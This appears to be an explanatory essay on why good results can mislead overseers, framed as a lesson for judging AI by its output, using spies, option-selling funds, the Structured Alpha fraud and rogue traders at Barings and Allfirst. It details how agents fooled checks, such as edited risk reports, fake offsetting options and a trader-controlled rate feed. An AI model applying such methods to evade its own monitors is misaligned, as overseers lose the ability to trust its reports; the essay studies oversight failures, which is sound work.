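# High performers who hid disloyalty or risk, and what their cases say about judging AI by its output

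## Why good results can mislead about the person who delivers them

Performance-based oversight means deciding how far to trust someone based on their results. Most organisations rely on it. A bank raises the limits of a trader who makes money, and an intelligence agency shows more secrets to an analyst whose reports turn out right. This usually works well enough because most people who do good work are also honest. But sometimes a person earns trust this way while hiding losses, stealing, inventing data or working for a foreign power. AI systems raise the same problem because developers and users judge them largely by the quality of their output.

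Economists call the party that delegates work the principal and the party that does it the agent. In this sense, a spy inside a ministry is the ministry's agent, though a disloyal one. When a homeowner pays a contractor for a new roof, the homeowner is the principal and the contractor is the agent. If the homeowner looks in the attic after the first heavy rain to see whether it is dry, that is an output check, because it examines the result. The homeowner could also ask the builders' merchant what the contractor bought, or send an inspector while the old tiles are off. These are process checks, which examine how the agent produced the result, using evidence the agent does not control. The contractor's own photographs would not count, because the contractor chose what to photograph and might have taken them on a different roof.

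### Three ways in which results and trustworthiness come apart

Suppose the homeowner lives abroad and the contractor emails a clean inspection report that he wrote himself. This is fabricated performance, in which the reported results are false. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, did the same when he published invented data about very small transistors.

The attic may also be dry only because no storm has yet tested a roof that the contractor fastened with half the nails. In this kind of case, which we can call hidden-risk performance, the results so far are real, but they come from taking a risk of large loss that the record does not show. Victor Niederhoffer, an American fund manager with years of high returns, sold other investors insurance against a fall in share prices, and a crash in October 1997 wiped out his fund. This can happen without anyone lying, and the agent may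 understand the risk no better than the principal does.

The remaining possibility is that the agent does the official job well and does harm elsewhere, like a contractor who builds an excellent roof but copies the house keys. Ana Montes was a leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and she passed secrets to Cuba for well over a decade while her superiors praised her work.

Nick Leeson, the trader who bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995, both reported nonexistent profits and made huge bets without his employers' knowledge.

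The division is useful because different checks work against each kind. A proper output check, such as looking in the attic, exposes fabricated performance. It won't reveal the missing nails until the storm comes, but the merchant's sales records might reveal them on the first day. Neither check reveals anything about the keys, because even a thorough examination of the official work can miss harm that the agent does outside it.

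### How far a good record should raise trust

A good record is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that loyal people are likelier than disloyal ones to have it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. The quantity that matters is a ratio:

P(good results if loyal) / P(good results if disloyal)

Multiplying the odds of loyalty by this ratio gives the revised odds. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, of whom 1% are disloyal. This 1% is the base rate, the share of a population that has a trait before any test. The odds that a given employee is loyal are 99 to 1. If every loyal employee earns a good review but only one in five disloyal employees does, perhaps because the others are distracted or careless, the ratio is 5, and the odds that a well-reviewed employee is loyal rise to 495 to 1. Of the 9,920 employees with good reviews,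 20 are disloyal, so the chance that a well-reviewed employee is disloyal is about 0.2%, down from 1% before the review.

If the disloyal employees all earn good reviews too, the ratio is 1. The odds stay at 99 to 1, so the agency learns nothing about an employee's loyalty from a good review.

Ten good years are better evidence of loyalty than one only if each year is a fresh test. In the example, the 20 disloyal employees who passed the first year may have passed because they are competent. If so, they will also pass the second year and the tenth, and the figure will stay at 0.2%. Meanwhile, the agency promotes people with good reviews, so these 20 will gain more access.

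A spy has strong reasons to be among those 20. Doing the job well leads to promotion, and promotion gives a spy access to more that can be stolen. The disloyal employee therefore wants good results at least as much as the loyal one, which pushes the ratio towards 1. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) gives the general form of this argument. In its models, one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The second person therefore benefits from building a reputation by providing accurate information or useful services, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. According to Bils, Judd and Smith's (2024) summary of later work on reputation, trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which destroys the trust.

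German intelligence believed that Juan Pujol was its agent in wartime Britain, but he worked for MI5, the British security service, under the code name Garbo. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes a report he sent before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, which said that a supposed informant on the Clyde had seen a convoy leave port in Mediterranean camouflage. The report was true, and its airmail postmark was from well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be of use. His German controllers replied that his last reports were "magnificent". In 1944 he helped persuade them that the main D-Day landings would come near Calais. According to MI5, Berlin awarded him the Iron Cross for what his case officer called his "perfect and cherished work".

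The Germans could check the convoy report against events and look at the postmark, and both checked out. But MI5 could supply a true but late report about as easily as a loyal German spy could, so the report was little evidence of loyalty. A report that reached Berlin in time to sink the convoy would have been much better evidence, because MI5 would never have sent it. In general, good results are evidence of loyalty when they require a sacrifice that a disloyal agent is unwilling to make.

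A record built up when little was at stake is a poor guide to how someone will act when the stakes are high. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, treats double agents as one of several resources for achieving surprise and asks when to use them. He infers that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes get large.

There is an argument that the ratio can't stay at 1. *Le Bureau des Légendes* (Galiani and Mettola La Giglia, 2026) models a double agent whom two rival organisations have coerced into serving both. In the model, effort depends on the double agent's type, so an organisation gradually learns the type from the work, and the arrangement always collapses eventually. In other words, the ratio is a little above 1 and the evidence accumulates. This seems plausible for people under duress. It is less convincing for a volunteer who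 enjoys the official job or needs it for access, and the collapse may take a long time.

Good results are good evidence of ability, because an incompetent person can rarely produce brilliant work. It is a mistake to treat them as equally good evidence of loyalty, because a disloyal person can act loyally whenever it suits them. People seem to recognise this asymmetry in everyday life. The psychology study *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* classes cheating on an exam as diagnostic of character and not plagiarising schoolwork as non-diagnostic, while for intelligence it classes good performance as diagnostic. However, *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports the opposite asymmetry for moderately moral behaviour, and suggests that the classic finding applies to extreme acts. Both studies examine how people judge, so they can't settle whether the judgments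 are right, but here the arithmetic agrees with the intuition.

The ratio can also fall below 1. If one honest fund manager in fifty has a flawless record, and one fabricator in two has one because it is easy to fake, the ratio is 0.04. A flawless record then raises the chance of dishonesty from 1% to about 20%. These numbers are hypothetical, but the principle holds wherever honest work seldom produces spectacular results and fabrication produces them easily.

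### What strong rewards do to work that nobody measures

So far the principal has been trying to guess an agent's fixed character, but rewards can also change what an ordinary, reasonably honest agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, try to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even where they have good, objective measures of output. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and a bonus on those draws effort away from the rest.

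One of their examples is a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. In the model, a job with neither of these is worth nothing to her, and the contractor will willingly work up to a certain number of hours for a flat fee, dividing his time as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns him extra money, while an hour spent on care is just as tiring and earns no bonus. He then puts every hour into speed, and the job is worthless to her. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk at all.

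In a milder version some of the unmeasured work survives. If the principal can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus per unit of measured work comes out as

B1 − (B2 × d)

where B1 is the value to the principal of one more unit of measured work, B2 is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of the measured kind. With B1 at 10, B2 at 8 and d at 1, the best bonus is 2, although each unit of measured work is worth 10. With B2 at 12 the formula gives a negative number, and the principal may do best to offer no bonus at all. If the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, a positive bonus shrinks further.

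Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill what the tests covered, and the model supports that concern. Flat pay is not the only remedy in the model. An employer can also assign the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a strong bonus for the first set doesn't draw effort away from the second. Or the employer can restrict employees' side activities, and in the model these restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure.

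The model leaves out deliberate deception. Its agents have costs and preferences about effort but no hidden loyalty to anyone else, so the principal never has to wonder who the agent really is. A footnote mentions a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who passed test answers to her students in 1989 to improve her own rating, which is fabricated performance in the sense above. But the formal treatment of cheating is limited. In another footnote, the agent can manipulate the measure, which wastes resources, and the principal weighs that waste against the genuine work that a bonus encourages.

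That gap limits the remedy. Flat pay works in the model because an agent with no bonus to chase is willing to divide his time as the principal prefers, but a spy is not. A fixed salary would have changed nothing for Montes, who already had a government salary. Economists who study deception start from different assumptions. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) lists a long-lived player with private information, rivals who observe that player's actions imperfectly, and a game with competitive elements.

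### The cases that nobody knows about

We know only about the cases that somebody exposed, which limits what we can learn from them. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud stays hidden, using the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, all of which suddenly needed new auditors. The new auditors had strong reason to examine these companies closely, and journalists and short sellers were examining them too.

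Earlier accounting research supports the assumption that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies. On that assumption, if frauds that began before the scandal then came to light three times as often among former Andersen clients as elsewhere, ordinary scrutiny catches at most one fraud in three, because even the intense scrutiny of those clients must have missed some. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 33% of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They divide the rate of exposed fraud by this share to get the true rate, and conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

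The companies settled these alleged frauds out of court, and the detection rate ranges from 29% to 52% depending on the measure of misconduct. The rate also describes companies, and there is no good reason to think that one in three embezzlers or spies gets caught. But with individuals too, more misconduct can go undetected than is caught.

The exposed cases are also not a fair sample of all cases. People who get caught may have been greedier, unluckier or less careful than those who don't. Journalists and authors then choose the cases that make good stories, so they give far more attention to a celebrated trader who ruins a bank than to a mediocre bookkeeper who steals for ten years. Someone who reads only the famous cases could conclude that brilliance is a warning sign, even if it only made those cases more likely to be written about.

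To estimate the ratio from earlier, we need to know how often loyal people deliver good results and how often disloyal people do. Books about high-performing traitors supply neither number, because they leave out the loyal high performers, the traitors who were bad at their jobs, and the traitors nobody caught. Learning about that last group requires a source that does not depend on the detectives' success, and such sources are rare. MI5 had one after the Second World War. MI5's *World War II* recounts that captured German intelligence records covered a further 115 or so agents whom Germany had targeted against Britain, so the British could compare their own list of spies with Germany's.

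## Investment strategies that look like skill until a rare loss

An insurer that covers houses against earthquakes collects premiums every year and in most years pays out almost nothing. Its profits look excellent until an earthquake comes, whether or not it has kept enough money to pay the claims. The business is legitimate if the insurer knows the odds and holds reserves. An investment manager who sells the same sort of cover with clients' money and presents the premiums as the result of skill is hiding the risk.

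Managers often sell this cover as put options. The buyer of a put pays a fee for the right to sell something at a fixed price (the strike price) on a set date. A put on a share index insures the buyer against a fall in the market. Traders call a put "out of the money" when its strike price is below the index's current level. A put far out of the money is cheap because the index has to fall a long way before the seller owes anything. In most months the seller keeps the fee and owes nothing.

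Investors know that high returns can come from high risk, so they rarely judge a fund by its returns alone. A common yardstick is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / standard deviation of returns

The Sharpe ratio divides a fund's return above the Treasury bill rate by its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns scatter around their average. A fund that earns 12% a year while Treasury bills pay 4%, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Someone who sells insurance against rare events has a very high Sharpe ratio until the first big claim, because the fees come in steadily and returns vary little.

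### A simulated fund that beat the market

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) shows how good such a record can look. Lo, a finance professor at MIT, invented a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners and used actual market prices to calculate what it would have earned from January 1992 to December 1999. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated and usually keep their strategies secret.) The fund starts with $10 million. Each month it sells as many puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as its collateral allows. The puts have strike prices about 7% below the index and expire within three months.

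| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Final value of $100 | $2,721 | $367 |

Lo gives the figures in the last row, 2,721.3% and 367.1%, as total returns. They must be closing values as percentages of the opening values, because his monthly figures compound to about 27 times and 3.7 times the starting value.

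In August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, the fund lost almost a third of its value. It then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have taken this as proof that the manager knew how to handle a crisis.

The fund's first trade shows the danger more clearly. On 20 December 1991 the index stood at 387, and the fund sold 2,300 contracts, each covering 100 units of the index, with a strike price of 360. When the contracts expired in March the index was at 411, so the fund owed nothing and kept about $1.1 million in fees. If the index had fallen by 20%, to about 310, the fund would have owed roughly $50 a unit on 230,000 units, or $11.6 million, which is more than its original capital and the fees combined. Falls of that size are rare, but the S&P 500 fell by about 20% in a single day in October 1987, a little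 over four years before the simulation begins.

Anyone who saw the list of trades would recognise the strategy at once, and Lo says that most sophisticated investors can avoid it. He therefore invented a second fund whose strategy is harder to recognise. It sells no options and trades 500 ordinary securities. Lo shows six months of its positions in one of them, a share that starts at $40. When the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raises its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. When the price recovers, it sells most of them. These trades, made partly with borrowed money, reproduce the gains and losses of having sold a two-year put on ten million shares at a strike price of $25, but they look like the trades of a manager who buys bargains.

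A process check may not expose hidden risk, even when it includes a complete and honest list of positions. An investor could study 500 tables like this one without noticing that the fund is selling insurance. Someone also has to work out what the positions would lose in a crash.

### How an unskilled manager can copy a skilled record

Lo's simulation depends on one decade of prices. Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) generalizes the argument, and their earlier working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), sets out the proof.

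Consider a manager with no skill who keeps the whole fund in Treasury bills. He picks an event that has a probability p of happening this year, such as a steep enough fall in share prices, and sells options that pay out if it does. He sells so many that a claim would take everything in the fund. Call the total payout Q for each dollar that clients have invested. If the options sell at fair odds, the fees come to p × Q. The original dollar plus the fees must just cover the payout, so

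1 + pQ = Q, which gives Q = 1 / (1 − p)

If the event doesn't happen, each dollar becomes 1/(1 − p) dollars, plus interest on the Treasury bills. If it does happen, the fund loses everything. Before interest, the expected value of each dollar is (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 1, so the bet has no expected profit.

When p, the yearly chance of the loss, is 10%, a surviving fund has grown by 11.1% more than the safe asset. In a Project Syndicate article, Young and Foster imagine the manager as a former physicist named Oz. His fund takes in $11 million from the options and earns 4% on $110 million of Treasury bills, a return of 15.4% before expenses. Oz collects more than $3 million for the year. With this strategy, he has a 59% chance of surviving five years and a 35% chance of surviving ten.

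The same trick can copy almost any winning record. If a skilled manager's excess returns would multiply the clients' money by M over some period, the unskilled manager has at least a 1/M chance of showing identical returns, without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. His chance of matching a manager who beats the safe asset by 10% a year for ten years is at least 1/(1.1^10), or 38.6%. The chance can be higher than 1/M because, according to the working paper, option sellers usually get slightly better than fair odds, as buyers will pay extra for protection.

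Suppose an investor is choosing among 1,000 managers. One hundred are skilled, beat the safe asset by 11.1% every year and never collapse. The other 900 are mimics who take the 10% bet. After five years, about 531 mimics are still in business alongside the 100 skilled managers, so a manager with a clean record has about a 16% chance of being skilled. After ten years, about 314 mimics remain and the chance is 24%. After twenty years, it is still only 48%.

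Unlike the disloyal employees' yearly reviews, each year here is a fresh test, but one that unskilled managers usually pass. Five clean years multiply the odds of skill by 1.7, and ten multiply them by 2.9. An investor would need 49 clean years to be 95% sure. The wait is still long under a more generous starting assumption. In *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, Noe and Young (2012) consider an investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be talented or a mimic. Even if returns are 8% above the market every year, that investor needs about 38 years of results.

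These figures depend on how many unskilled managers gamble. If only 90 of the 900 gambled and the rest had honest but mediocre records, about 31 gamblers would be left after ten years, and a clean record would mean a 76% chance of skill. Nobody knows how many actually gamble. Foster and Young cite research showing that many hedge funds that invest in shares have payoffs like those of someone who has sold puts, though they add that this doesn't prove the managers chose such payoffs deliberately. Lo found a similar pattern in an index of hedge funds that held emerging-market shares. From 1996 to 1999, the index gained only 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 but lost 1.49% for each 1% fall.

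### Why fees cannot separate the two groups

If investors can't recognise skill from a manager's track record, they might offer a contract that only a skilled manager would accept. Hedge funds commonly charge a yearly fee of 2% of the money they manage plus 20% of profits above a benchmark. The manager shares in the gains but doesn't pay back any losses, which encourages gambling. Foster and Young argue that none of four possible fixes would keep out managers who only mimic skill.

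Many contracts already contain a high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This restrains a manager whose results go up and down, but not a mimic, whose fund reaches a new peak every year until a loss wipes it out.

Delaying the bonus gives the disaster time to happen, but the delay hardly matters to a patient trader in Noe and Young's example. Their imaginary trader, Mr McCoy, takes a 5% risk of ruin each year and otherwise beats the market by 5%. A bonus of 20% of the excess pays him 1% of the fund in each year that he survives. If the bank instead pays him once, after five years, his excess return has compounded to about 28% and his bonus is about 5.5% of the original fund, which he has a 77% chance of collecting. Allowing for the risk of collapse, he can expect about 4.3% under either arrangement.

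Investors could also require the manager to put his own money in the fund. But the options are a fair bet, so on average his stake earns as much as it would in Treasury bills, and he still collects fees on everyone else's money. He may also be able to offset his own risk by making the opposite bet elsewhere.

The remaining proposal is a penalty for failure, and here the argument is less obvious. Suppose the manager must deposit a sum D, which he loses if the fund collapses, and earns a fee F if it doesn't. The target record multiplies money by M. A skilled manager never collapses, so he never loses the deposit. But he could have invested D himself and made D × (M − 1), so he accepts the contract only if

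F > D × (M − 1)

A mimic earns the fee with probability 1/M and loses the deposit with probability 1 − 1/M. He accepts if

F/M > D × (1 − 1/M)

Multiplying both sides by M turns this into the skilled manager's condition. For example, with the 10% bet and a deposit of $9 million, the skilled manager gives up $1 million in earnings on the deposit, and the mimic faces a one-in-ten chance of losing the $9 million. Each wants a fee of more than $1 million, so any deposit large enough to drive away the mimic also drives away the skilled manager.

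The proof assumes that the contract can depend only on returns, that the mimic can trade options at fair prices and almost no cost, that the skilled manager has equally good uses for the deposit, and that mimics care only about their average winnings. A cautious person would mind a one-in-ten chance of losing $9 million much more than the certain loss of a $1 million opportunity, so in practice a deposit should deter some mimics. Foster and Young reply that a cautious mimic could start several funds under different names, each with its own independent bet, so that his total income would stay close to the average. That is possible, but running a dozen secretly related funds costs money, and one stock market crash could ruin several of them together.

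Unlike a deposit, a threat of prison or public disgrace takes no money from a skilled manager in advance, so in the model it could deter mimics without deterring anyone else. Noe and Young therefore limit the impossibility result to contracts with limited liability, which cap how much a manager can lose, and say that severe personal penalties would work. But real skilled managers, unlike those in the model, sometimes fail, and a rule that punished every large loss would punish them too.

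Investors who look only at returns cannot write an ordinary pay contract that attracts skilled managers and reliably deters unskilled ones who mimic their returns. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that delayed bonuses and clawbacks, which make managers return past bonuses, will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. Lo's second fund suggests that investors would also need to analyse those positions and strategies.

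### What a better measure can repair

The Sharpe ratio can mislead even when no disaster is waiting, because it counts a surprisingly good year as risk. Suppose a fund beats the safe asset by 5% in five years and by 15% in another five. Its Sharpe ratio is 2. If it beats the safe asset by 100% in the eleventh year, the ratio falls to about 0.7, although the clients are much richer. A manager can therefore improve the ratio by selling the chance of very large gains and using the proceeds to raise returns in ordinary years. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how to choose options that maximize the expected ratio.

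A manager can also improve the ratio without skill by reacting to results. For example, cutting risk after a lucky first half of the year protects the good average, so the final ratio tends to be higher.

The same four economists proposed a remedy in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2002). For yearly returns the formula is

Θ = [1 / (1 − ρ)] × ln(average of x^(1 − ρ))

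Here x is the value at the end of the year of a dollar invested in the fund, divided by the value of a dollar invested in the safe asset, and ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The version published in 2007 compares the measure to the average of a power utility function, a standard way to express that each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

With ρ at 3, the measure averages 1/x² across years, and a higher average means a lower score. A year in which the fund matches the safe asset contributes 1. A year in which it doubles relative to the safe asset contributes 0.25, a year in which it halves contributes 4, and total ruin contributes an infinite amount. Large gains therefore never lower a manager's score, while large losses reduce it sharply. Because each year enters the average separately, a manager gains nothing by adjusting this year's risk to last year's luck.

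This blocks the two tricks above, and it keeps an unskilled manager from raising his expected score by taking bets like Oz's. Oz has a 10% chance each year of a score of minus infinity, which on average more than cancels his good years. But an investor who meets Oz after five good years sees only a fund that has grown by 11.1% more than the safe asset every year. The formula gives that fund a score of 10.5% a year, the same as it would give a skilled manager with the same returns.

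No measure computed only from past returns can distinguish the mimic from the skilled manager before the collapse, because until then their returns are identical. Lo's fund, Capital Decimation Partners, illustrates this with actual prices. On the monthly returns he prints, with ρ at 3, the manipulation-proof measure gives the fund more than twice the score of the S&P 500, because the 1990s contained no crash large enough to ruin it.

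Foster and Young note that managers can always game fees but can't game some performance measures. One reason is that a score can fall to minus infinity, but any fine a manager pays is finite.

One might try to estimate the chance of disaster directly and correct the score for it. Lo works out how much data this would take. If an event has a true probability of 5% a year, and an investor wants an estimate with a standard error of one percentage point, the number of years needed is

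0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475

Past returns can also make funds look more independent than they are, so spreading money across several funds may protect investors less than they expect. In Lo's model, two funds are unrelated in normal times, but both suffer when a rare catastrophe strikes. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening in each period, and its swings have ten times the variance of the funds' ordinary swings, the overall correlation between the funds is below 1%, but the correlation during the catastrophe is about 91%.

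### Honest mimics, and the collapse of Structured Alpha

This arithmetic doesn't depend on the manager being dishonest. Foster and Young say it makes little difference to investors whether the manager is a con artist or someone who has had a run of luck and thinks he can outsmart the market. Noe and Young make the same point about McCoy, who may be "simply delusional about his own investment ability". Unlike the swindler Bernard Madoff, who falsified his accounts, McCoy reports his returns accurately. He also breaks no law as long as he doesn't cover up what he is doing, since banks hire traders to take risks. So questioning his loyalty or searching his accounts for lies could turn up nothing, even though one bad month could ruin the fund. Even a collapse might not show whether he lacked skill, because a skilled manager with bad luck could have lost the money in the same way.

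Three former managers of Structured Alpha, a group of funds at Allianz Global Investors U.S., took risks and were also charged with fraud. The firm is part of the German insurance company Allianz. The funds used a portfolio of bonds or shares as collateral to buy and sell options, according to Portfolio Adviser's *AllianzGI and trio of ex-portfolio managers charged with 'massive fraud'*. By the end of 2019, about 114 institutions, including pension funds for teachers, clergy and bus drivers, had invested some $11 billion, and the strategy had earned more than $550 million in fees.

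Besides past returns, these institutions received risk reports that estimated how much the funds would lose in a market crash. The American markets regulator, the SEC (2022), alleged that the lead portfolio manager, Gregoire Tournant, altered such reports with help from two colleagues, Trevor Taylor and Stephen Bond-Nelson. In one report, the model estimated a crash loss of 42.1505489755747%, but someone deleted the first 2 and investors received a figure of 4.1505489755747%. In another document, someone changed a single-day loss of 18.26% to 9.26% by halving the 18 and keeping the decimals.

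The scheme ran from at least January 2016 until March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile and investors lost more than $5 billion. According to the SEC, the three managers then tried to hide what they had done, gave false testimony and met at vacant construction sites to discuss moving their assets abroad.

In May 2022 Allianz Global Investors U.S. admitted defrauding investors and failing to put key risk controls in place. It agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle the regulator's charges and, together with its parent company, over $5 billion in restitution. It also lost the right for ten years to advise registered American investment funds. Taylor and Bond-Nelson agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors U.S. Charged*, a grand jury indicted Tournant, who was chief investment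 officer of the company's structured products group.

Structured Alpha therefore combined hidden risk with fabrication. Its managers falsified some of the returns, but the false crash estimate probably did more to keep investors calm, because a record of returns cannot show how much a fund would lose in a crash. The reports looked like a process check but failed as one because the managers could edit them before they went out. Comparing the investors' copy with the model's original output would have exposed the missing digit in seconds, without a crash or any judgment about the managers' skill.

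## Rogue traders who controlled or disarmed the checks on their trades

Banks use segregation of duties to stop employees from altering the evidence about their own work, the way Structured Alpha's managers did. They divide tasks so that nobody both carries out a transaction and records or verifies it. A rogue trader, who makes large bets that the bank has not authorised, has to get around this separation unless, like Nick Leeson at Barings, he controls both the trading and the record-keeping. John Rusnak at Allfirst and Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale were subject to it, but their banks still lost $691 million and €4.9 billion respectively.

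### How a bank checks a trade

Suppose a trader buys futures on a share index. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, so the buyer gains if the index rises and loses if it falls. The trader works in the front office and enters the purchase in the bank's system. The middle office adds it to the trader's other positions and works out how much the bank has made and how much it could lose. The back office confirms the trade, settles it by paying or collecting what is due, and records it in the accounts.

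Confirmation means asking the other party to a trade whether the trade exists. If the trader invented it, the other party will have no record of it. Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same thing, such as the bank's list of its futures and the exchange's list. A trade that appears only on the bank's list is probably fictitious. If a trade appears only on the exchange's list, somebody has kept it off the bank's books.

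Futures also create a record of cash payments. The exchange requires a deposit, called initial margin, on every contract. Each day its clearing house collects cash from those whose positions lost value and pays it to those whose positions gained. A trader who hides a losing position must therefore keep finding cash for it, and someone else in the bank has to send that cash. A fictitious trade can show a profit on the bank's screens, but no exchange will pay that profit out.

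A check is missing if nobody carries it out, captured if the trader controls the people who carry it out or the data they use, and unread if it produces evidence of something wrong and nobody follows up.

### Barings: the trader ran the back office

Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992. He was authorised to do arbitrage, which means buying something in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. Futures on the Nikkei, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka. Someone who buys in one city and sells in the other earns the small difference in price whichever way the index moves, so Barings' managers considered the business low-risk.

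In fact Leeson spent two and a half years betting on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry. He also sold options on the Nikkei, much as Lo's invented fund did on the S&P 500. From mid-January 1995 the Nikkei fell, at times sharply.

Leeson also ran the back office, so he controlled the confirmation and reconciliation of his own trades. He hid the losses in a secret account, number 88888, and falsified the number and details of his trades in his reports. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the hidden losses were more than £20 million by the end of 1993 and more than £200 million a year later (Hansard, 1995).

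Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after the bank had set aside the same amount for bonuses. The accounts left out £185 million that Leeson had lost during the year, which would have turned the profit into a loss of £83 million. The group had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if somebody had discovered the losses at that point. By 27 February 1995 the losses had reached £827 million, and the cost of closing his positions brought the total to £927 million.

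Leeson controlled the paperwork in Singapore, but the cash to fund his losses came mainly from London. Managers there sent it without any independent check and without trying to match the requests to known trades. They generally believed they were lending to clients, yet nobody asked why clients had apparently been lent more than £300 million against only about £31 million of collateral. The credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. Just before the collapse, the money sent to Singapore was twice the group's capital.

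London also had some information about the secret account, but nobody analysed it. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who investigated the collapse for Singapore's government, found that Baring Securities received details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades daily, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

The profits alone should have led someone to investigate. At one point Barings' managers acknowledged that Leeson's arbitrage brought in more than 60% of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue. A nearly riskless trade seldom earns that much, because competitors can copy it and soon narrow the price gap. The Reserve Bank of Australia offers a partial excuse. Leeson's authorised business required very large positions across two exchanges and four subsidiaries, and senior managers in London didn't seem to understand its margin payments. This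 explains why large volumes and cash requests didn't alarm them. It explains less well why the profits didn't, since a large position that is properly hedged still earns little relative to its size.

In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and recommended that Leeson, as a trader, should not run the back office. Barings did not follow the recommendation. The outside auditor in Singapore, Coopers and Lybrand, considered the controls there satisfactory.

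### Allfirst: the duties were separate on paper

Allfirst was a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). Its treasury had a front, a middle and a back office, each under its own senior vice president, but all three reported to the treasurer, who was therefore responsible for both making trading profitable and controlling it. Promontory Financial Group's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002) reconstructs what went wrong. The investigators had about 30 days and called their findings preliminary, and the trader, Rusnak, refused to speak to them.

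Rusnak joined in 1993 and told his managers that he exploited price differences between currency options and currency forwards, which are privately agreed versions of futures. But he was mostly just betting on currencies. In about 1997 he bought a lot of yen for future delivery. The yen fell, and he began to invent options to hide the losses.

He usually entered them in pairs. Suppose he recorded selling a put on the yen to a bank in Tokyo for an illustrative $10 million, and buying another put from the same bank with the same strike price and for the same sum. The two payments cancelled out, so no cash had to move. The option he had "sold" expired the same day, but the one he had "bought" lasted about a month. By the end of the day the liability was gone and the books showed a $10 million asset, which hid $10 million of real losses. When the asset was about to expire, he replaced it with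 a new pair.

These pairs made no sense as trades. Options with different expiry dates should have different prices. The options were also "deep in the money", meaning the holder could have exercised them at a large profit, so no real buyer would let one expire unused. But Allfirst produced no report of options that expired on the day they began.

Confirmation should still have exposed the options, because the banks in Tokyo and Singapore had never heard of them. At first Rusnak forged confirmations from brokers. He mostly stopped in September 1998, apparently because he had persuaded a back-office employee that a pair of options with no net payment needed no confirmation. This may have suited the employee, who would otherwise have had to telephone Asia in the middle of the night. The employee told the investigators that more senior staff had agreed to skip these confirmations at a meeting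 in early 2000. The investigators could not verify that and noted that the practice had begun well before then.

The back office had little reason to press Rusnak. Its staff thought managers sided with traders because traders made the money. According to some documents from the time, he threatened to have back-office employees fired. The head of the back office collected e-mails about Rusnak's behaviour and took them to the treasurer, who called a meeting and asked everyone to treat each other with respect.

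Rusnak also gained control of the daily exchange rates that the middle and back offices used to value his positions. The rates should have come directly from Reuters, the news and data company, but they went first to Rusnak's own computer and from there to a shared database. An analyst who reviewed the system in 2000 wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure". When she asked why the back office didn't get its own rates, a colleague replied that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for the data feed.

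In early 2001 she and her successor obtained the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies Rusnak traded most, took their values from somewhere other than Reuters. Allfirst did not fix the feed until October 2001, and nobody checked whether Rusnak had altered past rates. Internal auditors were reassured because his rates matched independent ones at the time of the repair, but he seems to have stopped altering them in April, around the time the analysts obtained the spreadsheet.

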